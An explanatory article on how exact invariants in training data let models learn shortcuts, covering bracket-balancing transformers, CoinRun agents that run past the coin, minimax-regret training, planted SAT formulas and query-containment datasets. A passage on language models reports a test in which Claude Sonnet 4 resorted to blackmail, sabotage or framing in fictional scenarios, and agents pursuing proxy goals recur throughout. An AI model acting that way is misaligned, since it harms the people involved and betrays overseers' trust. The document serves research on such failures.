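# How invariants in training data let models learn constraint-exploiting shortcuts

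## What an invariant is and why training cannot see past it

Designers train a machine-learning model on a collection of inputs paired with the correct outputs, adjusting it until its outputs match, and then use it on new inputs. Every such collection has regularities of its own, such as the grass in most photographs of cows. Some regularities have no exceptions, and a model can score perfectly by relying on one of these without learning the skill its designers intended.

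An *invariant* is a property that every training example satisfies, whether or not the task requires it. A simple example is a coin that always sits in the same place in a video game. The *intended solution* is the rule or skill the designers wanted, which works on every input the task covers. A *shortcut* is a different rule that gives the right output as long as the invariant holds but can fail when it doesn't.

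The same problem arose with Clever Hans, a horse shown in Germany in the early 1900s who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small involuntary movements of the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Every ordinary performance had a visible questioner who knew the answer, so watching more of them could not have shown whether Hans was doing arithmetic or responding to the questioner.

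In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped the machine versions of this failure under the name "shortcut learning". In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, number of white pixels, location), and the network had learned location. They wrote that the difference between the learned rule and the intended one is "not something a neural network can possibly infer from the training data".

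### Training, and the two kinds of test

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training measures the gap between the network's outputs and the correct ones as a single number, the loss, and changes the weights in small steps to lower it. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a neural network whose layers let each position in a sequence use information from the others.

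Researchers usually set some examples aside at random before training and score the model on them afterwards. This held-out test catches a model that has only memorised its training examples. But the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they obey the same invariants. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs from a different source, which may break those invariants. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that passes the held-out test but fails the out-of-distribution test.

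### The argument

Let f\*(x) be the correct output for an input x. Suppose the generator, meaning the program or procedure that produces the training examples and their labels, only ever emits inputs for which some constraint c(x) = 0 holds. Call the set of all such inputs Z. The training loss of a model f on n examples is

L(f) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁), f\*(x₁)) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), f\*(xₙ)) ],

where ℓ measures the error on one example. Now take any other function g that agrees with f everywhere on Z. Each of x₁, …, xₙ lies in Z, so each term of the sum is the same for g as for f, and L(g) = L(f). The held-out score is the same sort of average over fresh inputs from the same generator. Those lie in Z too, and f and g tie again.

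The tie does not depend on the number of examples, n, or on the size of the network. Even a billion examples would leave it unchanged, provided they all came from Z.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) states the same fact algebraically. If v(x) = 0 on every training input, then f(x) and f(x) + Δ(x)·v(x) are equal on all of them, whatever function Δ is. One example in the paper is a majority vote among three voters, each voting +1 or −1, in data where voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1. The product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is then always zero on the training data, so adding any multiple of it to the majority function changes none of the training outputs.

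The argument shows only that these functions get the same score, not which of them training will produce. It also covers only the part of the loss that depends on outputs. Many training set-ups add a penalty on large weights (weight decay), and this penalty can differ between two networks with identical outputs on Z.

### Brackets of length 4

A string of brackets is balanced when every closing bracket closes an earlier opening one and no bracket stays open. Of the 2⁴ = 16 strings of length 4, six have two opening and two closing brackets, and only two of those six are balanced. Suppose the generator never emits the four unbalanced ones.

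| Strings | Number | Correct answer | Answer from counting | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` `()()` | 2 | balanced | balanced | yes |
| unequal counts, such as `((()` | 10 | not balanced | not balanced | yes |
| `())(` `)(()` `)()(` `))((` | 4 | not balanced | balanced | no |

The invariant is that every training string with equal counts is balanced. As a constraint, this is c(x) = 0, where c(x) is 1 if the counts are equal but the order is wrong, and 0 otherwise. All 12 training strings satisfy it. The rule "accept if the counts are equal" therefore scores 12 out of 12 on them, and so does the intended rule, which also checks the order. The counting rule scores 0 out of 4 on the withheld strings.

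Sixteen different functions, including counting and proper checking, score 12 out of 12, because a function could give either answer on each of the four withheld strings (2⁴ = 16). Counting is the worst of them, since it gets all four withheld strings wrong. Showing the same 12 strings again would not separate these functions, but adding `)(()` with its correct answer would lower counting's score to 12 out of 13. If `)(()` is used as a test instead, it is a *constraint-violating probe*, an input that breaks the invariant, has a known correct answer, and makes the shortcut and the intended solution give different outputs. Such probes are easy to write here because the invariant is obvious, but in a real dataset somebody has to find it first.

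### Correlations, leaks, and the other meaning of the word

An ordinary spurious correlation has counterexamples in the data. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard example of telling cows from camels when almost all the cows stand on green pasture and almost all the camels on sand. A detector for the colour green does well on these pictures, but it misclassifies cows on beaches, which a detector for the shape of a cow would get right. The loss is therefore slightly lower for the intended solution. A property with only a few such exceptions is a *near-invariant*. An exact invariant has no exceptions, so the loss does not distinguish the shortcut from the intended solution.

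In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good held-out scores. An exact invariant is a simple way to cause this. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes a measure of underspecification based on the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions out of distribution. For the bracket strings, there are at most sixteen such ways.

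Label leakage is a different defect, in which the input carries a trace of the answer left by whoever or whatever produced the label. D'Amour and colleagues retell a case that fits, though they class it as a "structural" failure. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information missing from the picture, so a model that uses the ink can outscore one that looks only at the skin. With an exact invariant, the intended solution already has a perfect score, so the shortcut can only equal it. No bracket in the 12 strings gives away the answer, either. Counting is part of checking for balance, and it is enough here only because four strings are missing.

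The word "invariant" has nearly the opposite sense in research on invariant prediction. As Aubin and colleagues describe it, a learner receives datasets from several "environments" and looks for relations between input and label that stay the same across all of them. The invariant relation (the shape of the cow) is the one worth learning, and the spurious one can be identified because it varies. But if the same constraint holds in every environment, the shortcut's relation to the label is as stable as the intended one, and comparing environments cannot separate them.

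### What breaks the tie

The usual account is that training ends with a simple function. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines this "simplicity bias" as neural networks' tendency to favour simpler hypotheses even when more complex and perhaps more robust ones are "equally compatible with the data". Geirhos and colleagues called it the "Principle of Least Effort", a phrase from linguistics, and stressed that what is easy depends on the network's design, the data, the loss and the training method. For example, a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut in their toy case, because it applies the same filters everywhere in a picture.

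Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how strong the preference can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle in each of 50,000 training images. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. After training, swapping the vehicle halves at random left performance perfect, but swapping the digit halves reduced it to chance. The networks had used only the digits, and neither training several networks together nor training on deliberately perturbed images changed this. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that do use the vehicle half.

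A way to make "simple" precise comes from data compression. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the rule p with the lowest total cost

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of bits per example that the rule's misfit wastes. They estimate L(p) from how many examples a network needs before it has learned the rule, so a simple rule is a quickly learned one.

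Exceptions to an invariant matter because their effect in the formula grows with the number of examples, N. Suppose the intended solution takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, but a few counterexamples make the shortcut use an extra 0.01 bits per example. The intended solution then has the lower total once N passes 5,000 / 0.01 = 500,000. If the invariant is exact, both rules fit perfectly and the second term is zero for both, so the shortcut has the lower total no matter how much data is added.

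Real networks are not ideal compressors, and Marty and colleagues saw theirs shift gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. Still, the predicted and observed dataset sizes for the switch had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments with coloured digits.

In a full-scale experiment on the bracket task, models did not consistently learn the simple rule. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers on strings of up to 40 brackets, leaving out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. They were then tested on 1,000 strings of the omitted kind. Sixty-six models accepted every one, as a rule that only counts brackets would. Only three rejected every one, as the intended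 rule requires, and 28, including those three, rejected at least 90%.

Depth made a large difference. Of the 66 pure counters, 61 had a single layer and none had two. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting, but it pushed two-layer models towards the intended rule. Runs that differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of the examples could end up more than 90 percentage points apart.

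The strangest group was 18 one-layer models that judged the missing strings by the first bracket alone. These models did not use that rule on the training data, where it fails. Li and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the rule early in training and then learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Such a model is still one of the tied functions, but it is hard to call it the simplest.

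Training examples can influence which rule a model learns even when none of them distinguishes the two rules. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 models on the original bracket data, and these rejected 31% of the missing strings on average. They then added strings that nest properly except for two surplus closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject such strings, so the two rules still scored equally, yet all 100 new models learned to count, and the average fell to 0.4%. Adding a different set instead, mostly strings whose counts nearly match, raised the average to about 50%. Wang and Murfet had meant this second set to make counting harder to learn, but their measurements suggest that it made proper nesting easier to learn.

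What counts as simple also depends on the learner. In Abbe and colleagues' experiments, transformers that read the input in both directions learned functions close to the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data. For the three voters, that polynomial is (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2. It equals the majority on all six permitted combinations of votes. When voters 1 and 2 vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, it gives +1, although the majority is −1.

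*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives a counterexample to the lowest-degree account as a general explanation. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations mirror what a transformer can compute. In its experiment, the training strings had 20 bits, and the last five were always 1. On test strings whose only possible 0 was among those last five, a transformer that reads from left to right scored 100%, which the program-length account predicted and the lowest-degree account did not. The constraint was as exact as in the bracket example, but the rule that was easiest for the network to learn was also the correct one.

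## A game agent trained with the coin always in the same place

The bracket models learned from examples labeled with the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards instead. It acts in an environment, such as a video game, and some of its actions bring a reward, which is a number. Training adjusts the agent's neural network to make actions followed by more reward more likely. The resulting rule for choosing the next action from the current screen is the agent's *policy*.

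The argument about ties carries over: two policies that collect the same reward in every training level get the same score.

### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing whether agents can handle unseen levels. The character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right, with monsters and other obstacles in between. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the coin. A program can generate a practically unlimited number of levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Even agents trained on 16,000 levels did noticeably worse on new levels than on their training levels. Agents trained on an unlimited supply, which met about 2 million different levels, did best.

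The coin was also at the far right in the held-out test levels, so an agent that ignored it and just reached the right-hand end could have scored perfectly.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agents do learn to play this way. In their version of the game, the coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns points. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place they could reach. The agents still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

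This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what it was rewarded for. "Goal" describes only the agent's behaviour here and does not imply that the network represents a goal. The reward was correct in every level, so the failure did not come from designers rewarding the wrong thing.

Langosco and colleagues wanted to distinguish goal misgeneralization from the more familiar failure in which an agent gets stuck or acts at random. Their formal test compares the probability of an agent's path under a policy that aims at some goal with its probability under an arbitrary policy. If the agent gets little reward but the goal-directed policy explains its path better, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. They tried this on artificial paths in a small grid. Paths that led to where the goal used to be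 had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random unless they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on watching the agents.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent running to the right will bump into some coins on the way, so a raw failure rate is hard to interpret. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would collect the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Their agents missed the coin a little less often than this baseline predicted, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training.

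Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found a small difference of the same kind in *CoinRun*. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random placement, while a crude policy that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. They thought the extra 3.63 percentage points might come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it kept running past coins in plain view.

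Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made a cleaner comparison in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and tested the same agents with the coin visible and with it invisible. The agents were equally skilled at dodging monsters in both conditions and earned nearly identical rewards, which suggests that they collected coins almost entirely by accident.

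### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of levels, some with the coin placed randomly. When just 2% of the levels (about 2,000 out of 100,000) had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. In these mixtures the coin's position is no longer strictly invariant, so an agent that always runs to the end loses some reward.

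Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only slightly, placing it anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and agents trained this way could then find coins anywhere. This result is more surprising because the training data still had an exact invariant, since no level had a coin in the first 80%. A policy of running to the last fifth of the level and only then looking for the coin would have scored just as well, but the agents learned the more general rule.

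### To the right, to the wall, or to the coin

The coin always lay next to a wall in the original training levels, so the shortcuts "run to the right" and "go to the wall" both fit them. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and each time passed through and kept going right.

The two parts of the agent's network were inconsistent with each other, though. The "actor" chooses the actions, while the "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come and is used to train the actor. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In the permeable-wall levels, the estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, but the actor kept the agent running straight on.

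The two parts learned different shortcuts even though they trained on the same levels and shared their image-processing layers. Inferring what an agent will do from what its critic values is therefore risky.

### Cheese in a corner, and a yellow line

Langosco and colleagues also ran two experiments in a maze game. In the original game, a mouse has to find cheese at a random spot. In one experiment, they trained an agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner and then tested it with the cheese elsewhere. The agent went to the corner and ignored the cheese. As in CoinRun, going to a place and going to an object both fitted the training data, and the agent learned to go to the place.

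Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese vary within a square region around the corner, and trained agents on regions of different sizes. Larger regions helped, but agents went on using location until the region was quite large, which they found somewhat surprising. One reason may be that enlarging the region only replaces the invariant "the cheese is in the corner" with "the cheese is near the corner", so an agent that heads to the corner and then looks around still gets every piece. But confining coins to the last 20% of a level left a similar invariant, and agents trained that way learned to find coins anywhere. The two experiments differed in the game, the training algorithm and the network, so it is hard to say which of these mattered.

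In the other maze experiment, the agent's target during training was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent could not rely on location. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its old target. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the agent could reach the gem only by going through the red line).

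The agent failed if the designers wanted it to collect lines, but did well if they wanted it to collect yellow things. The training reward fit both goals equally well, so the 89% reflects a bias in the network and the training method towards colour over shape.

Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a shortcut instead of the real task when the shortcut uses features the network learns more easily, or when it provides more frequent feedback. The simplicity preference described earlier would explain the first case. However, these experiments did not measure how easy each rule was to learn, so they show which rule the agent learned but not why.

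### Keys and chests

Frequent feedback may also explain why the agent in a third game learned a shortcut that never perfectly matched the reward. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest brings a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the supply of keys limited the reward, and collecting every key was a good strategy even though keys brought no reward by themselves.

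The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. So an agent can learn a shortcut without an exact invariant, if following the shortcut reduces its training reward only slightly.

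### How many exceptions are enough?

The 2% result raises the question of how rare the exceptions can be before training stops noticing them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a mathematical treatment. They compare the true goal (get the coin) with a proxy goal (reach the right-hand end) and sort levels by whether the difference matters:

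- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. CoinRun levels with the coin at the end are like this.
- A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than a set amount C short of the best possible score on the true goal. Most levels with the coin elsewhere are like this.

Write V(π, θ) for the *expected return* of policy π in level θ, which is the average total reward it collects there, with later rewards counting slightly less. The *expected regret* is the shortfall from the best that any policy could do in the same level:

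G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Running past a coin that was within reach gives high regret. Failing in a level that nobody could solve gives none.

Ordinary training tries to maximize average return over a fixed mix of levels. In practice, it stops slightly short of the best possible average, and ε is the largest shortfall allowed. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and rises to β after deployment. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

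By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, some policy passes as near-optimal in training even though it follows the proxy goal everywhere. After deployment, this policy falls more than βC short of the best possible average return. In training, following the proxy loses no return in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, because returns lie between 0 and 1. The average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the allowed shortfall.

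With an exact invariant, α is zero. The condition then holds even when ε is zero, so even perfect optimisation would not rule this policy out. This is the same tie as in the bracket example, expressed in rewards.

Theorem 2 concerns a different training objective, *minimax expected regret*. A hypothetical adversary looks at the policy and picks the mix of levels on which the policy's expected regret is highest, and the goal of training is to make that highest regret as low as possible. According to the theorem, any policy within ε of the best on this objective is also within ε of the best possible return after deployment, whatever the mix of levels there.

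This is because, if the agent can see which level it is in, some policy plays every level optimally and has zero regret everywhere. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one it meets after deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best on every possible mix must meet the minimax criterion.

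A small example shows how the two objectives differ. Suppose a coin is worth 1 and later rewards aren't discounted. Suppose also that the coin is away from the right-hand end in 1% of training levels (α = 0.01) and 90% of levels after deployment (β = 0.9). One policy always runs to the end and misses every moved coin, and another always gets the coin.

| Policy | Average return in training | Average return after deployment | Highest regret on any mix |
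|---|---|---|---|
| Run to the end | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Get the coin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

If training tolerates a shortfall of ε = 0.02, a policy of running to the end is acceptable because it loses only 0.01 in training, but it loses 0.90 after deployment. Under the minimax objective, the adversary would choose only levels with moved coins, and the policy's regret would be 1, above the permitted 0.02. Raising α to 5% would also solve the problem in this example, because running to the end would lose 0.05 in ordinary training.

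Theorem 1 implies only that a bad policy *can* pass, not that training will find it. The theorem is therefore consistent with Langosco and colleagues' success with 2%, and it would also have been consistent with a failure.

### What happened in the grid mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small grid games based on those of Langosco and colleagues. In one, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In another, the cheese, which was the true goal, usually lay on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tested 0% and 100%.

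With ordinary training, the agents in the corner and keys games followed the proxy goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun would therefore have been too small a share in the corner and keys games.

The regret-based methods keep a stock of levels on which the agent seems to be doing much worse than it could, and train on those more often. Some versions also alter these levels slightly to produce similar ones. In the corner game, all of the regret-based methods avoided the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with a smaller share. The strongest combination altered levels and calculated exactly the best possible return in each. It was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

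Researchers can calculate the best possible return exactly only because these games are so small. In a realistic setting, they would have to estimate it, for example from the best result the agent has achieved in that level so far. In the keys game, this estimate was too low in levels with few chests, because agents rarely got a high return there by chance. The regret therefore looked smaller than it was, and the method that makes changes to levels did worse than ordinary training.

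When Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training in the dish game from 200 million steps to as many as 1.5 billion, the failure gradually disappeared at a share of 0.1%. This would be expected from Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still helped less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

The dish game also gives more direct evidence about why an agent learns one rule rather than another. The agent's input was a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had deliberately marked the dish's position in six grids and the cheese's in one. When they cut the dish back to a single grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust when only a small share of levels were distinguishing levels. Adding copies made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents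 that went for the dish. The copies added no new information and only made the dish more prominent in the input.

Using regret as the measure also matters because it gives no weight to mazes in which no policy can score. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead trained on the levels where the agent scored lowest in the corner game, about 80% of the stock usually consisted of mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agent therefore had almost nothing to learn from and did badly even in ordinary levels.

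### What the guarantee assumes

The most important assumption is that training can reach distinguishing levels. The designers need not know the proxy goal or recognise such levels in advance, but the adversary must be able to find or make them. In the experiments, the regret-based methods failed when the starting levels contained no exceptions and changes to those levels could not create any. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that moved the cheese to a random place, the adversary produced the missing cases itself, and the agents learned to find the cheese even though the starting levels always had it in the corner.

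The levels must also give the correct reward. In CoinRun this is easy, because the game awards 10 points for the coin wherever it is. It is harder when a person has to judge a case the designers never thought about, and a wrong reward there would teach the agent the wrong behavior.

Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. Otherwise a single policy may have to compromise between levels that look the same but need different actions. Some regret is then unavoidable, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

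### Language models

Goal misgeneralization can also occur outside games and without any change to the network's weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknown variables, and in each example the computer asked for their values and then gave the answer.

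The model usually asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it asked a needless one when there were none. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after being told that 6 was 6. Its behaviour was closer to "ask at least one question, then answer", which also fits all ten examples, than to the invariant of asking two questions every time.

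Besides the worked examples, the prompt included an opening description of a computer that evaluates expressions with "zero or more unknown variables". This covers the case that went wrong, but the examples outweighed the description. Gopher dates from 2021 and made arithmetic mistakes even on these small sums, so the result is better evidence that the failure can happen than of how often it happens in current models.

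More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a test that puts a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar situations in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

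Even so, training on situations like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of conduct. Training on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice worked as well on the original test and better on the audits. These conversations contained 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly a tenth as many as the 10,000 transcripts.

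This resembles CoinRun in that a test close to the training examples gave more favourable results than other kinds of test. The resemblance is loose because Kutasov and colleagues did not identify a property that all the training situations shared and the model relied on, so they had no specific invariant to break. A shortcut that fits an exact invariant would also score perfectly on similar cases, whereas the plain transcripts left a failure rate of 15%. The audit results might have failed to improve for another reason, perhaps because refusing to blackmail someone has little to do with the other behaviour the audits measure.

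The advice conversations also had an invariant, since the user always faced the dilemma and the model never had to act. The training still carried over to situations where the model did have to act. The content of the answers seems to have mattered more than this invariant. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which a model rewrote the answers to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the failure rate on the original test was 19%.

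IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* (2026) describes a case closer to CoinRun. Language models trained by reinforcement learning relied on a prompt's writing style instead of learning when a request was harmful.

A language model's earlier training can also determine which rule it learns from examples that fit several. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had trained on first.

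## Hard problems whose training examples come from a fast generator

CoinRun's designers could have put the coin anywhere, so the regularity was easy to remove once someone noticed it. Other regularities come from the only practical way of making the data. This happens with computationally hard problems, for which every known method can take time that grows exponentially with problem size.

Training a network on a hard problem may take millions of examples with correct answers. A generator could pose random problems and run a conventional solver on each, but solvers are slow, so this works only for problems that are small or happen to be easy. The generator can instead start from the answer. For example, it can quickly multiply two large primes to make a factoring problem whose solution is those primes. Both methods restrict which problems can appear, and that restriction is an invariant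 of the dataset.

### Planting a solution

The textbook hard problem is satisfiability. A formula has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses such as (x or not-y or z). Each clause has three *literals*, and each literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment of truth values satisfies a clause if it makes at least one literal true, and the task is to find an assignment that satisfies every clause. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible assignments.

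A generator can avoid the search by choosing a hidden assignment first and then drawing only clauses that this assignment satisfies. In the simplest version, each of these clauses is equally likely. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) calls this version planted uniform k-SAT, where k is the number of literals in a clause.

Three variables, each either plain or negated, can form 2³ = 8 clauses. The hidden assignment makes all three literals false in exactly one of them, and the generator never emits that clause. The first literal is true under the hidden assignment in four of the eight clauses and false in the other four. The missing clause is one of those where it is false, which leaves four true and three false. So each literal agrees with the hidden assignment with probability 4/7, or about 57%.

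This small bias is enough to reveal the answer. A solver can guess "true" for each variable that appears plain more often than negated, and "false" otherwise. The guess is right about 75% of the time for a variable that occurs 21 times, 93% for one that occurs 101 times and 99% for one that occurs 301 times. This majority vote involves no search and never checks whether any clause is satisfied. *Subsampled Power Iteration* (2014) describes it as a very simple algorithm that is effective on such formulas.

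The vote is much weaker on sparse formulas. Random formulas with three literals per clause tend to be hardest at around 4.3 clauses per variable, where each variable occurs about 13 times. At that density the vote sets only about 70% of the variables correctly, but this is still a useful start. The algorithm in *On the random satisfiable process* (2008), designed with planted formulas in mind, begins with a majority vote and then corrects the mistakes.

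Changing which clauses the generator allows can remove this bias, but other traces remain. The table compares three rules for three-literal clauses, where "true" means true under the hidden assignment.

| Clauses the generator allows | Patterns allowed, out of 8 | Chance that a literal is true | Chance that two literals in a clause match |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one true literal | 7 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
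| at least one true and one false literal | 6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| an odd number of true literals | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the second rule, single literals show no bias, but two literals in the same clause have the same truth value only a third of the time. Under the third, even pairs look random, and the pattern appears only when all three literals are considered together. *Subsampled Power Iteration* gives a recovery algorithm for all such rules that needs on the order of n^(r/2) · log n clauses, where r is the number of literals that must be considered together to see a bias, or 2 if one literal is enough. For 10,000 variables, going from r = 2 to r = 3 multiplies the number of clauses needed by about 100.

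The third rule therefore removes the statistical bias and hides the assignment well from methods based on counting. However, it is also an exact invariant that makes the problem easy. It turns each clause into an equation modulo 2, and a solver that uses these equations can find the assignment by eliminating variables one at a time, as in school algebra.

Planted formulas always have a solution. If the task is to decide whether a formula has one, the generator also needs formulas that have none. A quick way to make them is to include a block of all eight possible three-variable clauses over the same three variables. Every assignment makes one of the eight false, so the formula has no solution, whatever other clauses it contains. But if every unsatisfiable training formula contains such a block, a model can score perfectly by looking for blocks. Testing the model on an unsatisfiable formula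 without one would expose the shortcut, but labeling that formula would require a slower method.

### Rewriting database queries

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) studied how data of this kind affects a trained model's measured accuracy. They used the problem of *conjunctive query containment*. A conjunctive query asks a database for everything that meets a list of conditions joined by "and". Query A is contained in query B if, on every possible database, B returns everything that A returns.

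For example, suppose query A returns every person x who has a friend y such that x is also a friend of y, and query B returns every person x who has a friend y who has a friend z. A is contained in B, because z can be x. In general, A is contained in B exactly when there is a way to match B's variables to A's that turns every condition in B into a condition in A. A proposed matching is quick to check, but confirming that A is not contained in B requires ruling out every matching, and there can be 10¹⁰ of them when each query has ten variables.

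To build their dataset, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster first labelled a seed set of query pairs with a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs. They then made 99 rewritten versions of each seed, using only changes that keep the label the same. Renaming a query's variables, for instance, cannot change what it returns. Each slow run of the prover thus produced 100 labelled examples. A model trained on this data reached 94.2% accuracy on a test set from the same generator.

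The test set also consisted of rewritten seeds, so it could contain only pairs reachable by rewriting a seed that the prover could label. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster therefore also evaluated the model on all 537,477,120 possible pairs of small queries and on 250,000 freshly sampled pairs of large queries. They concluded from their experiments that common ways of generating data produce biased datasets, which lead people to overestimate their models' accuracy.

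The exhaustive collection contains every small pair, so sampling can't have biased it, but it doesn't test large queries. Always answering "no" would also be right for more than 90% of its pairs, or over 483 million of them. Even an accuracy of 94.2% would be only a few points better than that, so the accuracy figure means little without a separate count of the "yes" pairs the model gets right. The large queries are closer to the cases where people would want a learned model, because exhaustive methods are slowest on them. But they are also a sample, and the procedure that drew them has its own regularities.

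### Why a fast generator samples an easier problem

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster also proved that this difficulty extends beyond their rewrites. The theorem uses definitions from complexity theory, where "fast" means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, evidence that a fast program can check. Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate, and query containment is in NP because a matching of variables is one. *coNP* is the class in which every "no" has a short certificate. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast program can translate every problem in NP into it without changing any answers. Satisfiability and query containment are both NP-hard.

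The theorem assumes that NP ≠ coNP, which implies that no NP-hard problem has short certificates for all its "no" answers. Most researchers believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Under this assumption, any fast generator of labelled examples for an NP-hard problem samples from an easier sub-problem. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Let G be a fast generator that turns a string of random bits r into an example x with its correct label, "yes" or "no".
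2. Suppose G can output x with the label "yes". Then some string r makes it do so. Anyone who has r can rerun G and watch x come out with that label. Since G is fast, r is also short, so r is a certificate that the answer for x is "yes".
3. In the same way, if G can output x with the label "no", the random bits that produce it are a certificate for "no".
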